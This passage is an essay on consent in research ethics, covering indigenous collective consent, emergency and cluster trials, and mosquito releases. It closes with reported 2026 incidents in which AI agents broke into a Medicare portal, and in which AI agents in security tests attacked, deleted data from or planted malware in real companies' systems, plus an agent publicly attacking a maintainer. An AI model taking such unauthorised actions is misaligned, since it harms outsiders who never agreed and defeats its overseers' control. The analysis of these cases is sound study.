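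The 2022 edition of Canada's national research policy has a chapter on indigenous peoples. Researchers must seek to engage a community if a study is likely to affect its welfare, and the two sides decide together how to do so. If the community takes part formally, the two sides should normally sign a research agreement before anyone is recruited. Individual consent is still necessary. Researchers must also consider members whom the leaders don't represent, and they may investigate the leaders' own conduct without the leaders' approval.

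*Social and Communicative Functions of Informed Consent Forms in East Asia* explains that Taiwan's law requires collective consent both for research on its indigenous peoples and for publishing the results.

*Seeking consent for research with indigenous communities* reviewed 38 guidelines and found that many made general statements about protecting communities without explaining how. Some researchers have worked out their own procedures. In a study of mercury poisoning in the Colombian Amazon, described in *Silent Burden of Mercury*, indigenous authorities first gave permission through community assemblies, and each participant then signed a consent form.

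The Declaration of Helsinki and the CIOMS guidelines concern health research, so neither was written for an experiment in persuasion on Reddit.

### When a member and her community disagree

Under the Declaration, CIOMS and Canada's policy, a community's approval can't oblige an unwilling member to take part. Suppose the Havasupai council approves a study that one member finds demeaning. She can refuse to give blood, but she can't stop the researchers from publishing conclusions about her tribe. If she could, any one member could block a diabetes study that all the others wanted. Her own consent protects her body and records, but protection of the tribe's reputation depends on collective consent, which the tribe may give even if she objects.

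It is harder to say whether a community's refusal should bind a member who wants to take part. The US committee noted in 1997 that international policy didn't address this. The committee thought that requiring both group and individual consent for genetic research was "too extreme", and recommended that researchers explain the community's objections to volunteers. But for samples that could identify their donors, it proposed separate agreements with the community, the family and the individual, each within the limits set by the larger group. That seems to let a community's refusal bind its members, although the committee also said that individuals' and families' rights over their samples should override the community's claims.

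The volunteer has a strong case, because the blood is hers, the research may help her, and her leaders may have refused for reasons she doesn't share. But her relatives can object that her genome also reveals facts about them.

One solution is to decide whose consent a study needs by looking at what it would use. A Havasupai woman in Phoenix can permit researchers to use her own blood and medical history, so she should be free to join a general diabetes trial even if the council objects. She can't permit them to enter the tribe's land or to publish findings about the Havasupai as a people. This approach works when she is one of thousands of participants and the researchers don't report results by tribe. It works badly in a very small group, where outsiders might recognise her relatives from her data even if the article never names the group.

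*Ask the people* describes workshops for Australian guidelines on genomic research with Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander peoples. After two rounds, the participants still hadn't agreed on whether researchers should expect to need collective or individual consent.

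## Field trials and emergency studies that cannot ask each person

A member of the Havasupai could decline to give blood, but a man unconscious after a car crash can't decline to join a study, and a woman living where researchers release experimental mosquitoes can avoid the insects only by moving away. Doctors could leave the man out if they knew he objected, but they have no time to find out. The mosquito researchers have time to ask everyone, but they can't keep the insects away from one house, so to honour one refusal they would have to cancel the release for the whole neighbourhood.

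### Patients who can't answer

In 1996 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began allowing some emergency trials to enrol patients without anyone's consent. *Community consultation and public disclosure for the Randomized Trial of Sedative Choice* lists the conditions. Among other things, the patient's life must be in danger, the available treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory, and the new treatment must start before the patient or a relative could consent.

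Researchers must first consult the community their patients will come from, usually through surveys or public meetings. According to *Exceptions to the rule of informed consent for research with an intervention*, the ethics committee must consider the community's views when deciding whether to allow the trial. The researchers must then publicise the trial's risks and benefits before it starts.

The best-known dispute over the rule concerned PolyHeme, a blood substitute that Northfield Laboratories made from human haemoglobin. In a US trial that finished in 2006, ambulance crews gave badly bleeding patients either PolyHeme or the usual salt solution. Ambulances rarely carry blood, so the usual treatment was arguably unsatisfactory. But patients in the PolyHeme group could keep receiving it for up to 12 hours in hospital, where donated blood was available. In an open letter, the bioethicists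 Ken Kipnis, Nancy King and Robert Nelson argued that the hospital stage broke the FDA's conditions, because blood was a proven treatment. Northfield hoped that delaying transfusions would prevent organ failure, but the trial was partly meant to test whether it did.

Among the 714 patients, 13.4 per cent of those assigned to PolyHeme died within 30 days, compared with 9.6 per cent of the others. The difference could have been due to chance. People could opt out by wearing a special bracelet, but only if they had heard of the trial. The organisers sent the FDA 2,993 survey responses, or about 100 for each of the 29 trauma centres in the trial.

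*Public Approval of Exception From Informed Consent in Emergency Clinical Trials* (Feldman, Hey and colleagues, 2019) collects the surveys that organisers of such trials sent to the FDA over two decades. Respondents' answers depended heavily on the question they were asked.

| What the survey asked about | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Running the trial in the person's community | 86.5% | 7.7% |
| Enrolling the person | 73.0% | 15.7% |
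| Enrolling a member of the person's family | 68.6% | 21.4% |
| Allowing trials without consent in principle | 58.4% | 24.8% |

The rest were unsure or didn't answer. The gaps may not reflect settled opinions, because different people answered different questions and the wording varied even within a single trial. Still, the gaps allow an organiser to get a reassuring figure by asking about the community and not about the principle. The FDA has never said how much approval is enough.

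The surveys also underrepresented African Americans and men. African Americans made up 16.7 per cent of those surveyed in the United States but 29.3 per cent of the patients enrolled there whose race was recorded. Men made up 42.9 per cent of those surveyed and 65.6 per cent of patients. Surveyed groups with more men or more African Americans tended to be less supportive. Some organisers had looked for likely patients, for instance by approaching motorcycle clubs about a trial on brain injuries. Fourteen of the 41 trials sent the FDA no survey data, though their organisers may have consulted people in other ways.

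These trials have enrolled more than 45,000 patients. If the patients had felt the same way as the people surveyed, about 7,000 would have refused and another 5,000 would have been unsure. Since the patients came more often from the less supportive groups, the number who would have refused might well have been higher.

Some trials use *deferred consent*, enrolling a patient first and asking for consent afterwards. *Use of deferred consent for severely ill children* discusses this approach for a trial in which waiting for a parent's full consent could have delayed treatment. A parent who later refuses can stop any further treatment in the trial but can't undo treatment already given.

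The strongest argument for the FDA's rule is that these patients can't consent to the usual treatment either. If that treatment is unproven, a doctor who gives it is also taking a risk with someone who hasn't agreed. This argument is much stronger for the roadside stage of the PolyHeme trial than for the hospital stage, where patients had an established alternative and there was more time to find a relative.

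### Whole villages and hospitals

In a *cluster randomised trial*, researchers assign whole groups, such as villages or hospital wards, to one treatment or another. Individuals can sometimes still refuse. *A single dose of azithromycin versus placebo for malaria in infants* describes a trial of the antibiotic in Mali, in which researchers obtained consent from the village, then the household, then the infant's caregiver. A mother could keep her baby out even if the rest of the village joined.

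The 2012 *Ottawa Statement on the Ethical Design and Conduct of Cluster Randomized Trials* noted that some treatments reach everyone in a group, leaving no meaningful way to refuse. A mother can't keep her baby out of a radio campaign, for example. An ethics committee may then waive consent, but only if the study couldn't otherwise take place and its risks are minimal, meaning comparable to those of daily life. Posters and leaflets about the study are a courtesy and don't count as consent. If researchers can still ask people before collecting data about them, they should.

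The emergency rule allows much greater risks, because the patients are already in danger and might benefit. Under the Ottawa Statement, the impracticality of asking everyone would not be enough to justify a village-wide experiment that carried a serious risk.

The Statement also says that a gatekeeper, such as a school principal, has the authority to let a group into a trial only if the gatekeeper's position includes the power to make such decisions and the group's members recognise it. Researchers may not assign whole groups simply to avoid asking individuals.

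That last rule is harder to apply than it sounds. *Gaps in the Ottawa Statement* (Goldstein, du Toit and colleagues, 2025) discusses hospitals that adopt a policy of using more or less of a sedative during heart surgery. Researchers have argued that patients can't avoid the policy because it applies to the whole hospital, but each patient gets the drug individually, and a doctor could presumably make an exception. If calling a treatment a policy removed the need for consent, researchers could test almost any drug without asking patients.

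In a trial at a Korean hospital, wards switched between replacing patients' drip lines every four days and replacing them only when there was a medical reason. According to *Routine Versus Clinically Indicated Replacement of Peripheral Intravenous Catheters in Adults*, the ethics committee waived written consent, but staff told patients about the study, and any patient could still decline or ask for a new line.

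Exceptions were much less practical in the FIRST trial, which assigned 117 American surgical training programmes to standard or more flexible limits on working hours. *Cluster‐Randomized Trials in Emergency Care Research* explains that programme directors consented but individual trainees did not, because everyone in a programme had to follow the same schedule. The organisers considered the risk minimal. A trainee who didn't want longer shifts could object to the director, but her only sure way out was to leave the programme. Hume's peasant was in a similar position, since he could escape his government only by leaving the country.

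In a stepped-wedge cluster randomized trial, every group eventually gets the new treatment, starting at randomly chosen times. Researchers often run these trials without patients' consent. *Identifying ethical issues in stepped-wedge cluster randomized trials* (Goldstein, Shaw and colleagues, 2026) reviewed a set of them. Of the 135 that reported on patients' consent, 55 hadn't obtained it, and 13 of those gave no reason. When the review appeared, the Ottawa Statement was the only international guidance written for cluster trials, and an update was in preparation.

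One question for the update is how to treat government programmes. Some researchers argue that if a government would introduce a health programme anyway, an ethics committee should review only the collection and analysis of data. Charles Weijer and Monica Taljaard, who helped write the Statement, reply that the government isn't acting as usual when it lets researchers choose at random which towns get the programme. They have a good case for reviewing the random choice, but the result is odd, since a government could introduce the same programme everywhere without asking an ethics committee, let alone each resident.

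### The votes in the Florida Keys

In 2016 the British company Oxitec wanted to release genetically modified mosquitoes in Key Haven, a neighbourhood in the Florida Keys. The released males would mate with wild females of the species that spreads Zika and dengue, and their offspring would die young. The FDA approved the trial in August. Many residents objected, so the local mosquito control board held two non-binding votes, according to the O'Neill Institute's *Genetically modified mosquitoes the key to eliminating Zika*.

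In Key Haven, 65 per cent voted against the trial. In the rest of Monroe County, 58 per cent voted for it, the public radio station WLRN (2016) reported. Most board members had said they would respect the voters' wishes, but Key Haven and the rest of the county disagreed.

The county's vote and Key Haven's vote both have a claim to count. Everyone in the county might benefit from a way to control Zika, but Key Haven's residents would live among the mosquitoes during the trial. If a county majority overruled them, it would be accepting a risk that mostly fell on other people. But if every neighbourhood could veto a trial for the whole county, the most reluctant one could block protection that people elsewhere wanted.

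The board's chairman, Phil Goodman, told KFF Health News that Key Haven's voters had received bad information about safety, but that he expected the board to look for another site in the county. According to Gov1's *Florida Voters Move GMO Mosquitoes Trial, Zika Solve Forward*, the board approved a contract with Oxitec three to two, and Goodman said that only two precincts had voted against the mosquitoes. Oxitec released a newer strain on other islands in the Keys in 2021.

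Moving the trial respected Key Haven's refusal without ending the project, much as a second plot of land helped buyers and owners reach agreement in the laboratory. It didn't give individuals a veto, because even in a precinct that had voted yes, residents who voted no could still end up living at the new site.

### Whose consent a mosquito trial needs

Before the votes, signs reading "No Consent" had gone up around Key Haven. Kolopack, Lavery and colleagues (2017) argue in *Informed consent in field trials of gene-drive mosquitoes* that a gene-drive trial doesn't need individual consent from most nearby residents. A *gene drive* is a genetic change that passes to more than the usual half of an animal's offspring, so it can spread through a wild population. The Florida mosquitoes didn't have one.

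Their argument is that there is usually no wrong here for consent to permit. Giving someone an experimental drug without consent would be battery, but researchers who release mosquitoes aren't doing anything to a particular person. Kolopack and colleagues therefore think individual consent may be necessary in three situations:

1. Researchers take blood or other medical data from someone.
2. They ask someone to answer a survey or questionnaire.
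3. They enter someone's home or land to release or collect mosquitoes, and record its location.

Ethics committees may waive or modify even these requirements. Kolopack and colleagues argue that asking everyone who lives nearby for consent would misrepresent the purpose of consent and could make important research impossible.

This limit also kept the baker in an earlier example from needing his rival's permission, and it has the same weakness here. People who put up "No Consent" signs believe that changing the insects around their homes wrongs them, so a rule that assumes otherwise won't persuade them. Kolopack and colleagues also point out that most trials would release males, which don't bite. That is reassuring for Oxitec's trial, but a gene drive that spreads will also reach females, which do. If a trial aims to measure whether residents catch less malaria, the researchers can't easily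 claim that they aren't deliberately changing those residents' surroundings.

Kolopack and colleagues accept that a trial still needs fair and legitimate authorisation. *Proceedings of an expert workshop on community agreement for gene drive research* reports that the literature often calls for the community to decide, but that researchers find no specific guidance on who should make the decision or how.

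The World Mosquito Program cannot ask every resident for consent, so it has relied partly on measuring public opinion. It releases mosquitoes carrying Wolbachia, a bacterium that makes them less able to spread dengue. In a trial in Yogyakarta, Indonesia, dengue cases fell by 77 per cent in the areas that received the mosquitoes, so a veto would have meant more dengue. The program has used what it calls a Public Acceptance Model, in which staff publicise the plan, survey residents, record and answer complaints, and have a group of local people review the work.

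A survey can show that most residents accept the mosquitoes, and complaints can reveal a problem that staff hadn't expected, but neither gives the minority a way to refuse. Regulators of some early trials of biologically modified mosquitoes required consent from each household. Household consent lets a family keep researchers and their equipment out of its yard, but mosquitoes released next door can still fly in.

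### Burkina Faso stops a trial

Target Malaria, a research project with funding from the Gates Foundation, released modified mosquitoes in Burkina Faso in 2025. The mosquitoes had no gene drive and were designed to produce mostly male offspring. Target Malaria (2025) said that the national biosafety and environmental agencies had authorised the release in July, an ethics committee had approved it, and the communities at the field sites had agreed.

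On 11 August the researchers released 16,000 male mosquitoes in the village of Souroukoudingan, according to ISAAA's *Burkina Faso Suspends Field Trials of GM Mosquito* (2025). A week later the authorities told them to suspend all activities, and on 22 August the research ministry announced that it had ended the project. APA News' *Burkina Faso ends flagship malaria project* (2025) reported that officials had sealed the project's facilities and would destroy the remaining samples.

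*After 'humiliating' raid, Burkina Faso halts 'gene drive' project to fight malaria* (Kupferschmidt, 2025) reported that the halt followed a disinformation campaign and that the government cited a lack of public support. But *Burkina stops Gates Foundation's anti-malaria campaign* (AFP, 2025) noted that the country's military rulers had also been pressuring other outside organisations. Neither the villages' agreement nor the government's order shows what most people in Burkina Faso wanted.

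The government could stop this project a week after the release because the mosquitoes had no gene drive to spread the change. If they had carried one, a refusal at that stage might not have stopped the change from spreading to villages and countries that had never agreed to it. A gene-drive trial therefore needs wider agreement before it starts, although nobody has settled how wide.

### People outside the study

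Goldstein and colleagues describe a gap in the protection of what they call *research bystanders*. In the EVITA Dengue trial, people who have yearly blood tests are research participants, but neighbours who are affected by the mosquitoes but not tested aren't, so the Ottawa Statement gives researchers no obvious way to protect these neighbours.

US rules have a similar gap. *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?* (2026) considers studies that deliberately infect volunteers with a disease. The volunteers learn about the risks and can refuse. But if the disease might spread outside the study, the rules set no specific limit on the risk to other people and don't require those people's consent. The legal scholar Holly Fernandez Lynch points out that this is hard to justify if participants and bystanders matter equally.

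Some writers think researchers should ask the people at risk, or their community, before such a study begins. *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* describes the alternative of isolating volunteers until they are no longer infectious, which brings the risk to others close to zero. This seems better where it is possible, because the burden falls on people who agreed to take part and researchers don't have to work out which other people, such as passengers on a volunteer's bus, they should ask. Isolation isn't an option in trials that release mosquitoes, because the release is what the trial is testing.

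The ethicist Jonathan Kimmelman argues that research ethics should protect bystanders because harming them can damage the cooperation that research depends on. This is a practical reason to protect them, but a weak ethical basis for doing so, because a bystander made ill by a study is harmed just as much if they never learn the cause and the research continues undisturbed.

### What happened when people refused

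All these studies can be compared by asking whether the people affected could have said no, and what would have happened if they had.

| Study | Who could refuse | Effect of a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| US emergency trials | Anyone who had opted out in advance, or a relative reached in time | The patient got the usual treatment |
| Antibiotic trial in Mali | The village, the household or the caregiver | That village, household or child stayed out |
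| Drip lines in Korea | Each patient | Staff made an exception |
| Surgeons' working hours | The programme director | The whole programme stayed out |
| Mosquitoes in the Florida Keys | Voters, without binding the board | The board looked for another site |
| Wolbachia releases | A household, for its own yard | Mosquitoes could still fly in |
| Mosquitoes in Burkina Faso | The villages beforehand, the government at any time | The government ended the project |

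The Malian and Korean trials came closest to individual consent because researchers could leave out individual people. Where that wasn't possible, the most workable substitute was to let a whole group refuse while the trial could still move elsewhere. Key Haven's vote was advisory, but it had an effect because the board could choose other islands. Objectors would be in a much weaker position if a trial could take place only in their town.

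Consultation is harder to judge. It may lead researchers to improve a trial or drop a bad one, but a project abandoned at that stage would leave little record. Feldman and colleagues also found that the FDA doesn't require researchers to report what they changed after consulting a community. So after more than 20 years of emergency trials, no one could tell from the agency's files how often a community's objections had made any difference.

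## AI agents acting on people who had not agreed

In 2026, AI agents entered government and company computer systems without anyone having planned it, and the owners found out weeks or months later. Researchers who release mosquitoes, by contrast, plan the release and have to ask a regulator first.

### The Medicare portal

In June, OpenAI was running an internal agent without the usual safeguards of its public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes what happened, using emails and text messages that the Australian government later released. The agent's task was to research medical spending. After failing to get unpublished data from a national health institute, it broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and took public and non-public data.

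Anyone may look up statistics on the portal, so the agent needed no special permission to visit it. But the agency didn't agree to let visitors run commands on its server by inviting the public to read its statistics.

The breach happened on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, but the company didn't email Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff found it the next afternoon. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

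According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating before giving a detailed account, but conceded that it should have shared its early findings sooner. The delay mattered because somebody else might have used the weakness, and the agency couldn't fix it without knowing about it.

OpenAI said in its email that it had no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or deleted any data. If the agent did neither, it wronged the government more than it wronged any patient. But the assurance came from the company responsible, and patients had no way to check it. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reports that the breach may have affected three other government systems, and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to Sam Altman about the late disclosure.

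OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and accepted that its models had acted without authorisation. It also promised money for cyber defences and a local response task force, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026). These remedies may help prevent another breach, but they went to the government and could not restore its chance to refuse.

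### Four tests that reached real companies

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, disclosed four incidents between July and September. All four happened in cybersecurity tests in which a model's task was to break into a made-up company. The model was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it connected.

| Model | Outsiders affected | What the model did |
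|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A company with the same name as the fictional target | Downloaded user data and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The owners of 15 systems, including a security company | Published malicious software, then used a leaked password or key to enter the security company's database |
| An internal research model | A company it found after scanning about 9,000 targets | Broke into an application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real |
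| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Several outside parties | Broke in after failing to abort its task |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Anthropic found the first three incidents. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later Anthropic began searching its own records, where it found three incidents, the earliest from April. It tried to contact the three organisations on 27 July but at first reached only two. Neither had noticed anything, and Anthropic began working with them to repair the damage. The fourth incident dated from January, but Anthropic found it only in August because its first search had missed some records.

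The security company's case shows how hard it can be to know whom to ask for consent. Mythos 5 did not know that the company existed. It published its software on the public registry from which most Python programs are installed so that the fictional company would download it, but the security company's scanner downloaded it instead.

The models had been told that their targets were fictional, which removed the reason to ask for consent. In July Anthropic therefore treated the incidents mainly as operational failures. After closer study, it concluded in September that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because it could reach the company's systems and the name matched. It almost never tried to check. When researchers reran parts of the incident with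 added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

The researchers also reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with a reminder to leave alone any system that the task didn't name. The model stopped 90 per cent of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next step, but only 40 per cent of the time when it came three steps earlier. An instruction at the start of a long task may therefore not reliably protect outsiders. In a recreated test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while two later models behaved similarly about 30 per cent of the time.

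A faulty set-up can't explain every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose. The model took unauthorised actions there too.

None of these break-ins raises the problem of unanimity, because each system had an owner who could have said yes or no. An agent could have respected a refusal by leaving the system alone, and the only result would have been an unfinished exercise or a less complete report on medical spending. A consent constraint would have been easy to follow and would have prevented the harm.

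### Unwanted emails and contributions

A consent constraint is less clear when an agent is only contacting someone, because asking for permission already involves contacting them. On Christmas Day 2025 Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go, received a thank-you email from an agent in AI Village, a public experiment in which several AI agents pursue a shared goal. Their goal at the time was to perform random acts of kindness. Pike responded furiously in a public post, and the organisers then told their agents not to send unsolicited emails.

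People often send each other unsolicited thanks, and a single email takes its recipient only a few seconds to read. Writing a letter of thanks takes some effort, which limits how many anyone receives. AI agents remove that limit, so thousands of individually acceptable messages could add up to a burden that nobody agreed to bear.

Volunteers who run open-source software projects already deal with AI agents they did not agree to. They invite strangers to propose changes, so an agent that submits one seems to have permission. In February 2026 an agent proposed a change to Matplotlib, a popular tool for drawing graphs. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain it, rejected the proposal because the project had reserved that task for human contributors. The agent then published a blog post accusing him of prejudice, for which it later apologised. At first Shambaugh had no way of knowing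 who was running the agent, so he had nobody to hold responsible.

Several software projects have narrowed what they invite the public to contribute. Gentoo, a version of the Linux operating system, banned AI-generated contributions in 2024. Matplotlib required each proposed change to have a human who understood it. LLVM, a set of tools for building software, adopted a policy in early 2026 that forbids agents from acting in its online spaces without human approval. The data-transfer tool cURL stopped paying for reports of security flaws after receiving too many worthless ones written with AI, so honest researchers lost the reward too.

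These rules are a form of collective consent, so individual volunteers may have preferred stricter or looser ones. The rules also make it much clearer whether an agent has consent to act. An agent that submits a change to a project that has banned AI contributions is ignoring an explicit refusal, as the Zurich researchers did when they posted AI-written comments on a forum that banned them.

### How much incident reports can show

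Incident reports show that agents sometimes harm outsiders and how long those outsiders may wait to hear about it, but not how often agents leave outsiders alone. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million records and found no other case of similar or worse severity. Four in 481 million is not a reliable failure rate, because only 9.2 million of the records showed possible signs of internet access, and most of the others probably involved no outsider to harm. The search also didn't count milder intrusions, and nobody has counted the times an agent could have entered someone's system and chose not to.

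Victims of break-ins often can't report them because they don't know about them. The first two companies Anthropic reached hadn't noticed anything, and Services Australia learned of the breach from OpenAI. The public record therefore depends heavily on what developers look for and decide to publish. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents with wide access to its records and staff, which should help.

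Unwanted messages are easier to notice, but the ones that become news aren't typical. Many people heard about the email to Pike because he is well known and was angry. They wouldn't have heard about a similar email that an unknown programmer deleted, or one that somebody enjoyed.

### What the developers' rules ask for

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents describing how their models should behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that Claude should give weight to the instructions of its *principals*, such as users and businesses, but only to the interests of third parties. So a user's objection to an action counts as an instruction, while a third party's objection is only a reason for Claude to think that the action would harm her.

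The constitution's closest thing to a rule of consent is users' right to make decisions about things "within their own life and purview", which gives them no authority over other people's lives. For example, if a programmer wants to fix a bug in a way that Claude thinks unwise, Claude may object but should then do it her way.

Under the constitution, Claude should mostly weigh the harms against the benefits when an action could harm others. The factors include how severe the harm would be, whether anyone could undo it, how many people it would affect, and whether the risk falls only on people who have consented to it. Claude should also take special care before a destructive action, because that is when pausing for a human to confirm is most worthwhile. The constitution contains a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to make weapons that could cause mass casualties, but none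 on affecting third parties without their consent.

Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgement to strict rules because rules can't anticipate every situation, but they accept that rules make more sense where errors are severe or a model's judgement may not be reliable enough. The Mythos 5 incident seems to meet both conditions. The model first reasoned that publishing its software on the real internet would be wrong, then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated. A firm rule against entering any system without its owner's permission would have left less room for that kind of reasoning, although a model could still misjudge whether the owner was real.

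OpenAI updated its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that, to minimise harm, models should respect firm safety boundaries and consider both foreseeable consequences and the circumstances of the people they affect. Like Anthropic, OpenAI thus sets some fixed limits but leaves much to be weighed case by case.

Two of the changes concern side effects. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a new rule that a model should treat its side effects as real unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise, even if the task is described as a simulation. Under this rule, the prompts in Anthropic's tests would not have been a good excuse. Mowshowitz objects that the rule should cover all effects. He is right, because Opus 4.7's attack on the wrong company was a main effect, not a side effect.

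The other change lets users explicitly override the rule that a model should control and communicate its side effects. Mowshowitz regrets this, though he notes it may make no practical difference given what users could already do. The change is odd as a matter of consent, because side effects often fall on other people, and a person can waive only the protections that exist for their own sake.

### The file store under each rule

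The office worker's AI agent could run on either company's model. The table compares a plausible reading of what the agent should do under each document with what it should do under a strict consent constraint. Both documents leave room for judgement, so a model might act differently.

| Step | Claude's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec | Consent constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge duplicate folders | Go ahead and keep a record | Go ahead and tell the worker | Ask everyone who uses them |
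| Delete old versions | Pause and ask her, or archive them instead | Limit the deletions, unless she explicitly orders them | Ask everyone whose work they contain |
| Let more people open the personnel records | Decline | Decline | Ask everyone named in them |

Under the two developers' rules, the agent checks mainly with the worker, who wants the change. It would do better to ask whoever the company has put in charge of the file store. But that person could give only gatekeeper permission, and a job applicant whose private letter is in the files would still not have consented.

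The agent could handle the old versions reversibly by moving them to an archive for 90 days and writing to each colleague whose files it had moved. Anyone who objected could get their own files back without stopping the rest of the plan. The notice would have to be prompt, because if it took as long as OpenAI's notice to Services Australia, it would arrive with only seven of the 90 days left.

An archive doesn't help with the personnel records, because closing them again after a complaint wouldn't make a colleague forget a salary she had already read. Unless the people named in the records have agreed, the agent should decline that part of the job and tell the worker why.

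## Surveys, votes and assemblies on the building and use of AI

No individual can refuse to live in a world with *superintelligence*, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published a Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the project has "strong public buy-in".

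*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, five Nobel laureates, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice and the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon among the first signatories. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatories in total.

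The statement doesn't specify which public has to buy in, what share of it, or who would check. Buy-in could mean a favourable opinion poll, the advice of a representative assembly or a binding vote, and these give people very different amounts of power.

### What the polls asked

Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, complained that AI developers had never asked humanity whether it agreed. "We did", he said, "and they think it's unacceptable." The institute had surveyed 2,000 adults, all in the United States.

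Respondents to the survey firm Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) first read a description of "superhuman AI", including the arguments over whether to build it. Then 64 per cent said that developers should either never build it (30 per cent) or wait until they could confirm that it was safe and controllable (about 34 per cent). If the people who said never didn't change their minds, support for building it couldn't rise above 70 per cent, however good the evidence of safety.

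The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 16 per cent of respondents accepted development through normal business or as fast as possible, with only 5 per cent choosing the fastest option. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95 per cent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That overstates the result, because his 95 per cent includes people who were unsure or were content to leave the matter to business.

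Newer polls also find most Americans wary of AI. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll from December 2025, and *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) presents one from June 2026. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) covers a September 2026 poll by Bryson Gillette, which defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an Associated Press-NORC poll from the same month.

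| Date | Respondents | View | Share who held it |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Registered voters | Develop AI carefully, not rapidly | about 80% |
| June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Companies shouldn't build smarter-than-human AI until they can show it can be controlled | 82% |
| June 2026 | The same voters | Ban systems more powerful than today's, instead of setting mandatory safety standards | 21% |
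| September 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Oppose companies building superintelligent AI | 58% |
| September 2026 | US adults | AI is developing too fast | 64% |

The two June results show how much people's answers depend on the question. Most of those voters wanted proof of control first, but when the pollster offered mandatory standards as an alternative to a ban, they preferred the standards by 66 per cent to 21. Their support for government oversight of AI was always a majority, but it ranged from 59 to 78 per cent across eight wordings. The polls therefore have some value, but a claim that the public has agreed to a particular policy should quote the exact question.

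### One country, and the cost of waiting

All these respondents were American, and people elsewhere see AI differently. In a 2025 survey of 25 countries, Pew Research Center found that about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 16 per cent of South Koreans. The share of people who trusted their own government to regulate AI ranged from 22 per cent in Greece to 89 per cent in India. Opinions also change over time. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that the share of Germans who thought AI products did more good than harm rose by 12 percentage points between 2022 and 2025.

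A prohibition would also harm some people. In the 2025 poll, 83 per cent called curing diseases a good reason to build AI that matches human experts. If superintelligence would cure an illness that kills 500,000 people a year, a ten-year delay would lead to five million deaths among patients who never agreed to it. Several signatories reply that AI tools built for medicine could find the cures without superintelligence. If they are right, waiting would do little harm, but nobody knows whether they are. Poll respondents who say developers should wait for proof of safety also haven't said how long they would wait, or whether they would give the same answer if they had the illness.

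A survey can still settle one question about consent. If an action needs everyone's permission, a single sincere refusal is enough to show that permission is missing, and the 2025 poll found hundreds. It can't work the other way round. Even if all 2,000 people in a random sample said yes, as many as 0.15 per cent of the population might refuse, since a sample that size would miss them all about one time in 20:

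0.9985²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

Among American adults, 0.15 per cent is about 400,000 people. The respondents were giving a pollster their opinion and had no reason to think that their answers would permit or forbid anything. They also couldn't give permission for the people the pollster didn't call.

### Votes on data centres

People who live near AI data centres have had more direct power. In August 2025, Tucson's city council unanimously refused to annex land for Project Blue, a large data centre, though the developer continued to pursue it outside the city limits.

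In April 2026 voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, decided by about two to one that the city must get their approval before it gives tax incentives to large projects. Katzenberger (2026), in *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum*, calls the measure a first-of-its-kind restriction on future data centres. It came too late to affect the data centre already under construction there.

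Monterey Park, California, went further in June and banned data centres altogether. The measure passed by 10,321 votes to 1,362, and only another vote can lift the ban, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*. CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026) reports that the ban stopped at least one project that was nearly ready to build, but adds that such protests rarely succeed.

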